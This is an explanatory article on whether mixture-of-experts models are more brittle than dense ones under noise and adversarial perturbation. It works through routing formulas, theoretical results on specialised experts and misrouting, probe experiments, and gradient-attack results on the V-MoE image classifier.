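# Are Routed and Sparsely Activated Models More Brittle Than Dense Ones?

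## How routed models work and what brittleness would mean

A mixture of experts (MoE) is a neural network, or a layer of one, that contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only some of them on any given input. A small extra network, the router, scores the experts for each input and selects which ones run. That selection is the input's route. A dense model has no router and applies all of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to every input. In a dense model, how much the network can store and how much computation each use requires rise together. Developers turned to MoEs because the design separates the two. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) note in *OLMoE*, their paper on an openly documented language model of that name, that Google's Gemini 1.5 uses the design and that OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly does too.

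A routed model can also fail in a way a dense one cannot, by sending an input to the wrong part of the network. This plausibly happens most often on inputs that differ from the training data or that someone has deliberately altered. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether this makes routed models more brittle, partly because they define brittleness differently and choose different dense models for comparison.

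### One token through one layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, $x$. The token passes through a stack of layers. In a dense model, each layer includes a feed-forward network, which transforms every token with the same weights. An MoE layer replaces this network with several smaller ones. Each MoE layer has its own router, so a token gets a new route at each one.

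Most current models use top-k routing, which runs only the $k$ experts with the highest router scores. If $r_i(x)$ is the score of expert $i$, $E_i(x)$ is that expert's output and $T$ is the set of selected experts, the layer computes

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_{i \in T} w_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{\exp(r_i(x))}{\sum_{j \in T} \exp(r_j(x))}.$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and a token consists, unrealistically, of just two numbers, $x = (1.0,\ 0.5)$. The router stores a pair of weights for each expert and multiplies the token by them. If the pair for expert 1 is $(1.5,\ 1.0)$, its score is $1.5 \times 1.0 + 1.0 \times 0.5 = 2.0$. If the other three scores are 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0, the layer keeps experts 1 and 2, and experts 3 and 4 do not run for this token. The softmax function (the fraction in the formula) then turns the two remaining scores into positive weights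 that add up to one. It raises $e$ to each score, which gives 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their sum, 10.11. Expert 1 gets a weight of 0.73 and expert 2 a weight of 0.27. If expert 1 outputs $(4,\ 0)$ and expert 2 outputs $(0,\ 2)$, the layer's output is the weighted sum, $(2.92,\ 0.54)$.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) uses this form. OLMoE applies the softmax to all the experts before it selects any. The same scores would then give experts 1 and 2 weights of 0.58 and 0.21, and the remaining fifth of the weight would go to experts that never run. The choice seems to matter little on ordinary text. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) reports no obvious difference in loss (the error that training tries to reduce) from rescaling the selected weights. The choice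 could matter more on a strange input. Suppose the router gives nearly the same score to all 64 experts in an OLMoE layer, which runs eight of them. Each of the eight gets a weight of about 1/64, so together they contribute about an eighth of a full-strength output. If the softmax covered only the selected experts, each would get about 1/8, and the layer would produce a full-strength output from a nearly random choice of experts.

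A routed model may use only a small share of its parameters on each token. The French developer Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, and its *Changelog* (2026) lists the model as a mixture of experts. The company's announcement, reproduced in Linternaute's *Le Chonk* (2026), gives one trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active, meaning used on any one token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral published the weights on 29 October with a model card that puts the active count at about 52 billion, and the model runs four of 128 experts at each step, plus one that always runs. Either count makes the active share about 5%. This is higher than the 3% of experts selected because other parts of the network, such as the attention blocks that carry information between tokens, run every time. OLMoE uses a larger share, with 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion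 parameters active.

### Balance, capacity and shared experts

Without some corrective pressure, routers tend to collapse. The few experts that a router favours early get more training, improve, and attract still more tokens, while the others sit idle. The usual remedy is load balancing, a training pressure that spreads tokens over the experts. Its common form adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i.$$

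Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens whose route includes expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average weight that the router gives to that expert, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pressure. With four experts and $k = 2$, if tokens and weights are spread evenly, $f_i = 0.5$ and $P_i = 0.25$ for every expert, and $n$ times the sum is 2. If all tokens go to the same two experts with equal weights, it is 4. Muennighoff and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, and Teng and colleagues set it to 0.001. Another method leaves the loss unchanged and adds a running correction to each expert's score before selection. After each batch, the correction decreases for overloaded experts and increases for underused ones.

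Both methods can push a token away from the expert that would have handled it best. Teng and colleagues point out that a strong penalty can also hurt task performance, because it works against specialisation, the degree to which experts compute different functions and serve different inputs. Their larger complaint is that balancing evens out how many tokens each expert receives but does not improve how well the expert handles them. An expert can receive its full quota of tokens and still do poorly on the ones that reach it by mistake.

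Some systems add a hard limit, called the expert capacity, on how many tokens each expert can process in one batch. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and $k = 2$, there are 2,000 assignments, or 500 per expert if they are split evenly. A system with 25% headroom would set the capacity at 625. Once an expert is full, it skips any further tokens assigned to it, and a token skipped by all its assigned experts passes through the layer unchanged. OLMoE is "dropless", meaning it has no capacity limit and processes every assignment.

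A shared expert runs on every token, whatever the router selects. In the smaller model that Teng and colleagues trained, two of the eight experts that run on each token are shared. Muennighoff and colleagues tested a shared expert, found it ineffective and left it out, but Li and colleagues got their best results from a design that includes one. Both groups were judging ordinary performance. A shared expert is attractive for limiting brittleness because part of each layer's output always comes from a component trained on all the data, even when the router chooses the other experts badly.

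### Two hypotheses

The argument for brittleness makes three claims. First, an expert learns only from the tokens routed to it, because an unselected expert produces no output and so gets no training signal from the task. Second, the router also learned from the training data, so it may rank the experts badly when an input is unusual. Third, a misrouted input goes to an expert that wasn't trained on similar inputs, which causes a larger error than a dense network would make by using the same block for every input.

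Teng and colleagues give a careful version of this argument, in which the router need not fail badly. Imperfect scores, balancing pressure or a change in the data can each cause misrouting, where a token goes to a plausible expert but not the best one available. They argue that these lower-ranked experts have had weaker training on such tokens, so an occasional routing error does more harm than its size would suggest.

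Each expert in a routed model trains on only part of the data by construction, but that part can still be large. OLMoE trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, and with eight of 64 experts running for each token and the load evenly spread, each expert would have processed about 640 billion of them. How narrow each expert's share was is an open question, though Muennighoff and colleagues report that OLMoE's experts specialise by subject and vocabulary. Even with specialised experts, a bad route does little harm if the experts compute nearly the same function on an unusual input.

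The rival hypothesis starts from the same separation and predicts the opposite. A dense block has to serve Python code and legal prose with one set of weights, and a correction that helps with one can spoil the other. Separate experts should interfere with each other less. They also give the model more capacity, and there is some reason to expect capacity to help. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, build on a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke about the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. Any function with $P$ parameters that fits $N$ data points of dimension $D$ exactly has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

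$$\sqrt{\frac{N D}{P}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of parameters halves this lower bound on sensitivity. The bound does not depend on computation, so an MoE might get the same benefit while adding almost no computation per input. But the theorem only allows a larger model to be less sensitive and does not guarantee that it will be.

Puigcerver and colleagues treated this as an open question. The extra parameters might make an MoE more robust than a dense model, but abrupt changes of expert and a router that neglects most of its experts might make it less robust. Both hypotheses can be right about the same model. Separating the experts could help on inputs that the router sends to suitable experts and hurt on the rest, so the average over a test set would depend on the proportion of each.

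### Unfamiliar inputs, hostile inputs and three measures

One of the two sources of unusual inputs is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives later. In a standard example, researchers train a classifier on the clean photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, then test it on copies with added noise or blur. They do not choose the noise to defeat that particular model.

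An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, to make the model err. Formally, the attacker looks for a change $z$, no larger than a limit $\epsilon$, that makes the loss $\ell$ on the correct answer $y$ as high as possible:

$$\max_{\|z\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f(x+z),\,y).$$

The simplest attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel of a photograph would raise the loss, then moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 1, a viewer would not notice the change, but the classifier may now label a dog as a cat. Tests on shifted data use whatever inputs occur, while an attack searches for the worst case close to one input. In an MoE, an attack can also cause errors by changing which experts the input is routed to.

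"More brittle" can mean that the MoE is less accurate than a dense model on hard inputs, or that it falls further from its own normal accuracy. These two measures can disagree. For example, a dense model might score 76% on clean photographs and 50% on blurred ones, while an MoE scores 80% and 52%. The MoE is more accurate on blurred photographs, but it loses 28 points and the dense model loses 26. The MoE is therefore the better choice for a blurry camera, but someone who has only clean test results should trust them less for the MoE than for the dense model.

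Brittleness can also mean a sudden jump in the output after a tiny change in the input. A top-k layer can jump at a routing boundary, the set of inputs at which a selected and an unselected expert have equal scores, because a tiny change there can make the two swap places. In the worked example, expert 3 needs to gain only a little over 0.2 on expert 2 to replace it. Such a jump may not affect accuracy if both outputs lead to the same answer. A smooth network can also change its answer after a tiny change in the input, if its output changes steeply enough to cross a decision boundary.

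### Which dense model to compare with

All of these measures need a dense rival, and an MoE has no obvious one. For Mistral Large 4 it could be a dense model of about 50 billion parameters, which does a similar amount of computation per token, or one of a trillion, which takes up a similar amount of memory. OLMoE shows how much hangs on this even for ordinary accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 54.1%. The dense models of about one billion parameters that Muennighoff and colleagues tested scored between 31.1% and 48.5%, so OLMoE beat them all. Among six dense models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters it beat only Llama 2 7B. (These models also differ in training data, so architecture explains only part of the gaps.)

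Robustness comparisons also depend on whether the models are matched on computation or on total size. Puigcerver and colleagues match their dense models to the MoE on computation, and they cite earlier work that found larger dense networks resist attacks better. An MoE that wins such a match may therefore owe the win to its extra parameters. That advantage is useful to a buyer with a fixed computing budget, but it is little evidence about routing itself. If an MoE loses to a dense model of equal total size, the cause may be that it did far less computation on each input.

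A comparison should also hold training compute equal, but this is hard to do while keeping total parameters and data equal. An MoE that uses about a fifth as much computation per token as a dense model of the same total size can train on roughly five times as many tokens with the same training compute. Li and colleagues repeated data so that they could equalise total parameters, training compute and the amount of distinct text. They trained nearly 200 models of about two billion parameters and more than 50 of about seven billion, and found that MoEs with around 20% of their parameters active could beat dense models under all three constraints. They tested ordinary performance, so either type of model could still do better on corrupted or hostile inputs.

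## Theory: specialised experts under noise and misrouting

How sharply an MoE reacts to a small change in its input depends partly on the experts and partly on the switches between them. Puigcerver and colleagues give a bound that adds the two parts (their Lemma 1) and a separate theorem about the experts alone. For that theorem, they fix each training input's expert in advance, so no switch can occur. They also make every expert linear, so its output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, with fixed weights. The Lipschitz constant of such a function is the length of its weight vector, $\|w\|$, because the small change that affects the output most points in the direction of $w$.

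### Experts whose data do not overlap

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers. Half of the training inputs lie along the first axis, like (2, 0), and the correct output is three times the first number. The other half lie along the second axis, and the correct output is three times the second number. A dense linear model has to fit both halves, so it learns the weights (3, 3), which have length 4.24. With one expert per axis, the experts learn (3, 0) and (0, 3), each of length 3. All three fit their training data perfectly. But moving the input (2, 0) by 0.1 in both coordinates changes the dense model's output by 0.6 and the expert's by only 0.3.

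The two axes are orthogonal subspaces, meaning sets of directions at right angles to each other. If the data lie in $E$ such subspaces and each subspace has its own expert, the dense model's weights are the sum of the experts' weights, and by Pythagoras

$$\|w^*\| = \sqrt{\|w_1^*\|^2 + \dots + \|w_E^*\|^2}.$$

$w^*$ stands for the best dense weights and $w_i^*$ for the best weights of expert $i$. When the weights of all $E$ experts have the same length, each expert's sensitivity is $1/\sqrt{E}$ times that of the dense model. Using four experts therefore halves the sensitivity, and using 64 reduces it to an eighth.

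Theorem 1 extends this to data that are only roughly orthogonal:

$$\|w^*\|^2 \ge \sum_{i=1}^{E}\Big[\|w_i^*\| - \epsilon_1\|X^\top y\| - \epsilon_2\sum_{j\neq i}\|X_j^\top y_j\|\Big]_+^2.$$

Here $X$ and $y$ are the full set of inputs and targets, $X_j$ and $y_j$ are the part that goes to expert $j$, and the plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. $\epsilon_1$ is small when each expert's data fit well into its own subspace, and $\epsilon_2$ is small when the data of different experts barely overlap. If both are zero, the theorem reduces to the earlier result. As they grow, the brackets shrink until the theorem guarantees nothing.

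Puigcerver and colleagues also give a case in which the experts have larger Lipschitz constants than the dense model. The second expert's inputs are the first expert's inputs with the signs reversed, and the targets are the same. In the simplest version, inputs of 1 and −1 both have the target 1. The experts learn weights of 1 and −1. No single weight fits both examples, and the dense model's best compromise is a weight of zero. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore zero, compared with 1 for each expert.

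This counterexample is correct, but it gives little reason to prefer the dense model, which now outputs zero for every input and misses every target by 1. A Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity without regard to accuracy, so it is useful for comparing models only when they fit the data about equally well.

The geometry matters because when all experts receive inputs that cover the same directions in the same proportions, the dense weights are an average of the experts' weights, and an average can't be longer than the longest of them. A second theorem in the paper replaces the requirement of orthogonal data with a requirement that the experts' tasks differ enough, with each difference weighted by how the data are spread. Because of the averaging, different tasks alone never meet that condition, so the experts' inputs must also point in different directions.

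### A noise filter at equal total size

Puigcerver and colleagues give each expert as many weights as the whole dense model, so their MoE has $E$ times as many parameters. But in the two-axis example, half of the experts' weights are zero and could be left out. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, leave out such weights in their model, so they can compare an MoE and a dense model with the same total number of parameters, apart from the router.

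Sun and colleagues divide the input, a list of numbers, into $k$ blocks, with one expert per block. Each clean input has a signal in one block, the active block, and zeros elsewhere. The correct output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the active block, with true coefficients $\beta_i^*$. Without noise, a dense linear model could match the experts exactly, since its weights for the inactive blocks would multiply zeros. Sun and colleagues then add random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every number, including those in the inactive blocks. They intend the noise to represent interference among the activations inside a large network.

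With unlimited training data, the weights that minimise the expected squared error are

$$\beta_{\text{dense},i} = p_i\,(p_i\Sigma_i + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\Sigma_i\,\beta_i^*, \qquad \beta_{\text{expert},i} = (\Sigma_i + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\Sigma_i\,\beta_i^*,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs whose signal is in block $i$, $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of that signal and $I$ is the identity matrix. Both formulas shrink the true coefficients towards zero, since larger weights let through more noise. The dense model has to shrink them further. Its weight for block $i$ is useful for only a fraction $p_i$ of inputs but passes on noise from that block for all of them. In the MoE, the experts for the silent blocks don't run, so their noise never reaches the output.

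A small case makes the sizes concrete. It is a worked illustration, calculated directly from the model's definitions, and not an experiment. Take two equally likely blocks of one number each, with signal variance 1, noise variance 0.25 and true coefficients of 1. The expert's weight is $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$ and the dense model's weight for each block is $0.5/(0.5+0.25) = 2/3$. The expected squared errors are

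$$\text{specialised: } (1-0.8)^2 + 0.8^2 \times 0.25 = 0.20,$$

$$\text{dense: } \left(1-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + 2 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times 0.25 = 0.33.$$

The first term in each line is the error from shrinking the weight, and the second is the error from the remaining noise. Shrinkage, noise in the active block and noise in the silent block each contribute 0.11 to the dense model's error.

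Sun and colleagues prove that if every input reaches the right expert, the specialised model's error in this setting is never higher than the dense model's, for any number of blocks and any amount of noise. The advantage can also persist under noise that was absent in training. In the small case, if the noise variance rises to 1 after training and every input still reaches the right expert, the specialised model's error rises to 0.68 and the dense model's to 1.00.

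### The cost of a wrong route

The same case can show what happens when an input reaches the wrong expert. Keep the signal in block 1, which determines the correct output, and add to block 2 a signal of the kind that normally appears there, multiplied by 1.5. Suppose this always causes the router to select expert 2. That expert responds to the contamination and never sees the real signal, so

$$\text{specialised: } 1 + 0.8^2 \times (1.5^2 + 0.25) = 2.60,$$

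$$\text{dense: } \left(1-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times 1.5^2 + 2 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times 0.25 = 1.33.$$

Both results are bad (a model that always output zero would have an error of 1), but the specialised model's error is almost twice the dense model's. The dense model also responds to the contamination, but it still uses the real signal.

If a fraction $q$ of all inputs are of this kind and the rest are clean, the two models have equal average error when

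$$0.20(1-q) + 2.60q = 0.33(1-q) + 1.33q,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.095$. So the specialised model is better on average until about 9.5% of inputs are contaminated and misrouted, and worse beyond that. The threshold belongs to these particular numbers and is no estimate for any real system. The damage also depends entirely on the route. If the router still selected expert 1, the error would stay at 0.20, because that expert doesn't see block 2, whereas the dense model would have an error of 1.33 either way.

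Theorem 4.4 in Sun and colleagues' paper covers this kind of contamination, and its formulas lead to the same conclusion but give different values: 1.80 for the specialised model and 0.58 for the dense one. The first line of the proof gives 1.33 for the dense model, so the later simplification appears to contain a mistake. The formula for the specialised model leaves out the variance of the real signal, which the wrong expert misses completely. In Remark 4.5, they acknowledge that a dense model might handle such inputs better, particularly when only these two blocks occur, as in this example. They describe a trade-off in which specialised experts do well when routing is correct but can do harm when it fails badly.

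### How good can the router be?

So far, the example has assumed that the router is perfect on clean inputs. Sun and colleagues justify this assumption with a theorem that a simple statistical classifier can learn "nearly perfect" routing from a practical number of examples. The theorem bounds excess risk, which is how much worse the learned router is than the best possible one. When the blocks are hard to tell apart, even the best possible router may make many mistakes.

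That happens in the small case, with two equally likely blocks of one number each. The best possible router picks the block whose number is further from zero. The active number has variance 1.25 and the silent one 0.25, so the router picks the silent block for about 27% of clean inputs. These mistakes occur mostly when the signal is weak, which limits the harm, but they still raise the specialised model's error on clean inputs from 0.20 to about 0.31, close to the dense model's 0.33. The same router also picks the right block for some contaminated inputs, so the average error on contaminated inputs falls from 2.60 to about 1.90. These changes lower the break-even share from 9.5% to a little under 5%.

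Bigger blocks make routing much easier because the router can compare many numbers at once. With ten numbers per block and the same variances, the best router misroutes fewer than 1% of clean inputs, so the theorem's picture of an excellent router is reasonable when each block contains plenty of signal. But the same router sends about 85% of contaminated inputs to the wrong expert, because it follows the strong false signal they contain.

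Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts*, derive a formula for how ordinary noise affects routing. They treat the inputs that belong to each expert as a cluster around a centre. If $D$ is the distance between an input's own cluster centre and that of the nearest wrong cluster, and $s$ is the standard deviation along the line between them with noise included, the chance of a wrong route is

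$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. At $D = 4$ and $s = 1$ the chance is 2.3%. Noise with the same variance as the cluster's natural spread raises $s$ to 1.41 and the chance to 7.9%. Sun and colleagues' blocks differ in which numbers vary and share the same centre, so the formula doesn't carry over directly. In both models, though, the router's accuracy depends on how distinct the experts' inputs are compared with the noise.

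Sun and colleagues also give the router an easier task than it has in most MoEs, because it learns from examples labelled with the correct block. This fits MoEfication, which takes a trained dense network, groups its neurons into experts and then trains a router to choose among them. An MoE trained from scratch has no such labels and must learn the experts and the router together. Sun and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the experts find structure in the data first and the router then follows, but that work doesn't establish how accurate the resulting router is on noisy inputs.

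### A linear rival is a weak one

The linear setting particularly disadvantages the dense model, which must apply the same weight to a block whether it contains a signal or only noise. With 64 equally likely blocks instead of two, the dense model's error rises to 0.94, barely better than outputting zero every time, while the specialised model with perfect routing stays at 0.20. Real dense networks trail MoEs of similar size by far less. They are non-linear and can learn to suppress a block that appears to contain only noise.

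In the small case, the best predictor of any kind runs both experts and weights each output by the probability that its block is active. A non-linear dense network could learn to approximate this predictor. The theorem therefore shows the value of choosing which features to use for each input, and an MoE with a separate router is only one way to do this.

Sun and colleagues tested a non-linear version on artificial data with a perfect block structure. Both models were two-layer networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, which lets a network suppress weak signals. With mild noise, the MoE was between 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points more accurate in four runs, and the noise reduced its accuracy less in each. But the researchers gave the MoE the correct route for every input, while the dense network had to infer which block mattered, so part of the gap may come from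 that extra information. The paper's comparison of trained image classifiers on noisy photographs uses learned routers, but the two models in that comparison also differ in image resolution.

### Probes on a real language model

A more demanding test uses T5-small, a small language model. Sun and colleagues froze the model and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take its internal activations as input. For the MoE version, they grouped the activations into blocks, trained one probe on each, and then trained a router to predict which probe would have the lowest loss. The dense baselines were single linear probes with three standard penalties on large weights (Lasso, Ridge and Elastic Net), which should provide some protection against noise. They trained everything on clean activations, then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 at test time, which could mislead the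 router as well as the probes. The table gives the drop in performance, in percent, so lower is better.

| Task | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic Net | MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 10.78 | 12.27 | 10.55 | 8.60 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 10.25 | 12.39 | 12.19 | 7.67 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 11.61 | 10.45 | 9.31 | 7.98 |
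| AG News (topic of a news item) | 5.19 | 5.98 | 3.92 | 7.75 |

The MoE lost the least on three tasks, but on AG News it lost more than all three dense probes and nearly twice as much as Elastic Net. A general noise filter would be unlikely to produce that result, though it could if noise causes more routing errors on that task or if the useful features don't divide neatly into blocks.

The paper's appendix has a second set of results for the same tasks and noise level, which complicates the comparison. In these results, Lasso loses 31.7 points on AG News and four versions of the MoE lose between 25.8 and 26.9, so the MoE is ahead. However, the losses on that task are several times larger than in the first set, and the appendix's MoE figures are the best from a search over penalty strengths. The AG News result is best regarded as unsettled. All of these figures are drops, so they can't be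 used to tell which probe was more accurate under noise.

Sun and colleagues also altered the text itself. When they swapped adjacent words twice per sentence, Lasso lost 23.4 points on CoLA and the MoEs lost between 10.7 and 17.6. This gap is not clear evidence that the MoEs are more robust, because CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatical, and swapping words can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. A probe that correctly classified the altered sentence as ungrammatical would then be marked wrong. On MNLI with two typing errors, where the correct answer should rarely change, the losses were nearly the same, at 9.1 points for Lasso and between 8.7 and 9.4 for the MoEs.

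### Do trained experts have separate inputs?

In both theories, the advantage comes from experts whose inputs occupy different directions. Sun and colleagues found some support for this in Llama 2 7B, a dense model. After they removed small activations and sorted the rest into 20 groups, rough blocks appeared, most clearly in the early layers. But the sorting was designed to bring out blocks, and removing more activations made them sharper, so the results show that such a structure can be extracted but give little indication of how strong it is.

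Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, measured the inputs of experts in six open MoE language models, including OLMoE. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best describe the tokens it receives. They then divided the distance between different experts' directions by the typical variation within a single expert's inputs. A ratio well above one would indicate cleanly separated experts. Across 18 layers, the ratio ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969. Different experts' inputs were therefore about as far apart as different regions of one expert's inputs, and far from occupying orthogonal subspaces.

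Training experts to have separate weights may not help to separate the experts. *Geometric Regularization in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a training penalty that was meant to make the experts' weights orthogonal but increased their overlap by up to 114%. The experts' outputs also overlapped about 1,000 times more than their weights did, and the two measures were not significantly correlated, though there were only seven data points.

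The noise-filter effect can survive some overlap. When Sun and colleagues gradually added a shared nuisance signal to all the blocks of an artificial dataset, the specialised classifier stayed between 9.1 and 10.0 percentage points ahead of the dense one. However, the specialised classifier was again given the correct route for every input, and overlap would probably do much of its damage by causing misrouting.

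Overlap between experts may also make misrouting less harmful. Tian and colleagues found that real routes are selective. When they replaced a token's route with another set of experts used just as often, the part of the token that the experts' directions failed to capture grew by a median of 28%. But in DeepSeek-MoE, a selected expert captured on average only 2.6 percentage points more of the remainder left by higher-ranked experts than the best unselected expert did. A token that narrowly misses its proper expert would then usually reach one trained on similar inputs, unlike in the two-block example, where the wrong expert holds no information about the real signal. However, these measurements describe the experts' inputs, and two experts with similar inputs can still compute different outputs.

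## Adversarial attacks on image classifiers

If neighbouring experts are as alike as Tian and colleagues' measurements suggest, an attacker should gain little by pushing a token from one to another. The most direct tests of this use image classifiers, and most assume a white-box attacker, who has a full copy of the model, including its weights.

### How gradient attacks search

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes a single step based on the signs of the loss gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter:

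$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\big).$$

If an image has two pixels with brightness 100 and 150, gradients of 0.3 and −0.02, and a limit of 4, FGSM brightens the first pixel to 104 and darkens the second to 146. The gradient is reliable only close to the original image, so darkening the second pixel may stop helping the attack well before 146.

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

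$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big[x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel beyond the limit back to it. With steps of 1, the example image becomes (101, 149) and then (102, 148). If brightening the second pixel now raises the loss, the next two steps give (103, 149) and (104, 150). AutoPGD works the same way but adjusts the step size during the search.

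All three methods can miss adversarial examples, so a model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

### V-MoE and two dense rivals

Puigcerver and colleagues attacked V-MoE-B/32, an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. It has 12 layers. In every second layer, 32 experts replace the feed-forward network, and the router sends each token to two of them. The main dense model for comparison, ViT-B/32, has the same 12-layer backbone without experts. They also trained a larger dense model, ViT-B++/32, to roughly match V-MoE's accuracy on clean pictures. They pre-trained all the models on JFT-300M, a private collection in which a picture can have several labels, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet.

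The table includes smaller versions of V-MoE, which also run two experts per token. Computation is in billions of arithmetic operations per image. The JFT-300M column gives the share of images for which the model's top label was correct.

| Model | Total parameters (millions) | Active parameters (millions) | Computation | JFT-300M correct (%) | ImageNet error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 102.1 | 102.1 | 8.9 | 39.3 | 19.3 |
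| V-MoE, 2 experts | 130.5 | 130.5 | 12.1 | 40.5 | 18.9 |
| V-MoE, 4 experts | 187.1 | 130.5 | 12.2 | 41.4 | 18.7 |
| V-MoE, 8 experts | 300.5 | 130.5 | 12.2 | 42.7 | 18.0 |
| V-MoE, 16 experts | 527.2 | 130.5 | 12.3 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| V-MoE, 32 experts | 980.6 | 130.6 | 12.4 | 43.5 | 17.8 |
| ViT-B++/32 | 193.6 | 193.6 | 17.9 | 42.9 | 17.2 |

Puigcerver and colleagues describe V-MoE as more robust than dense models that use the same amount of computation, but the amounts are only roughly matched. V-MoE uses 39% more computation per image than ViT-B/32, and ViT-B++/32 uses 44% more than V-MoE.

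The researchers ran PGD for 40 steps at a range of limits on how much each pixel could change. Each step was a fortieth of the limit, so a pixel could reach the limit only if its gradient kept the same sign throughout. V-MoE made fewer errors than ViT-B/32 over a wide range of attack strengths on both datasets, and ViT-B++/32 did about as well as V-MoE. AutoPGD, run for 100 steps, produced the same pattern but was slightly more effective against every model. For example, at a limit of 0.001, ViT-B/32's top label on JFT-300M was wrong for 74.4% of pictures under PGD and 75.7% under AutoPGD, compared with 60.7% of clean pictures. V-MoE still made fewer errors than ViT-B/32 after the researchers fine-tuned both models on adversarial examples.

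V-MoE was more accurate under attack than the smaller dense model. It is harder to tell whether it also lost less of its own clean accuracy, because it started 1.5 points ahead on ImageNet and the paper plots the ImageNet errors under attack without giving the numbers. Judging by the larger dense model, robustness here seems to have mostly followed clean accuracy. That model has a fifth of V-MoE's total parameters, so a dense network could provide about the same robustness with much less memory.

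Versions of V-MoE with fewer experts allow a cleaner comparison. With only two experts, the router always runs both, so it cannot send a token to the wrong one, yet the amount of computation is almost the same as with 32. On JFT-300M, robustness improved as the number of experts rose from two to 16 and then stopped improving, so making the router choose did not make the model more brittle in this test. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, however, all the versions with more than two experts were about equally accurate under attack, even though error on clean images fell from 18.7% with four experts to 17.8% with 32. Puigcerver and colleagues report no error bars, so small differences between versions may be noise.

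The researchers also tried overloading V-MoE's experts, an attack that isn't possible on a dense model. Each expert has limited capacity, so an attacker might be able to make the model skip some tokens by sending too many to a few experts. The researchers added the load-balancing losses to the loss that the attacker maximises, and found no significant advantage. But they gave these losses the same small weight as in training, 0.005, so the attack still aimed mainly to produce a wrong label. An attack that put more weight on overloading the experts might work better.

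### Routes that change with little harm

To measure how much attacks changed routing, Puigcerver and colleagues compared each token's two experts before and after the attack. For each token, they divided the number of experts in both pairs by the number in either pair. They then averaged the results over all tokens and subtracted the average from one. If a token's experts change from 3 and 7 to 3 and 9, the pairs share one of three experts, so the change for that token is two thirds.

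In the first MoE layer, this measure peaked near 0.2 under PGD and around 0.5 under AutoPGD. These values would mean that 30% and 75% of tokens changed route if each affected token swapped one of its two experts, or 20% and 50% if each swapped both. Either way, AutoPGD changed many more routes than PGD but reduced accuracy only slightly more.

Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts on either side of a routing boundary give similar outputs, which makes them partly redundant there. This similarity would also keep the routing part of the bound in their Lemma 1 small, because that part grows with the difference between the experts' outputs. The researchers argue that the experts can't be interchangeable everywhere, because V-MoE would then be no better than ViT-B/32 on clean images.

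This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the experts' outputs directly. Half of V-MoE's layers have no experts and process every token with the same weights, which may also limit the effect of routing changes. The swapped expert may often be the one with the smaller weight, and sending a few patches to the wrong experts need not change the image's predicted label.

If the result is due to redundancy among experts, it shouldn't be extended to models with strongly specialised experts, where Sun and colleagues expect routing errors to do more harm. Puigcerver and colleagues point out that too much redundancy wastes capacity, so a developer who makes experts more distinct to improve clean accuracy may make the model somewhat less tolerant of routing errors.

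An attacker may not need to change the route to fool a routed model. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports an experiment on a model whose routers were trained to resist attack. About 76% of attacks left every route unchanged, and more than half of those still fooled the model.

### Urban and highway experts

Experts can also be specialised by design. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024) used two complete networks as experts, one trained on urban traffic scenes and the other on highways, for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. A small gating network takes features from both experts as input and weights their outputs, using either one weight per expert or a separate weight for each class. Some versions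 pass the combined output through an extra layer.

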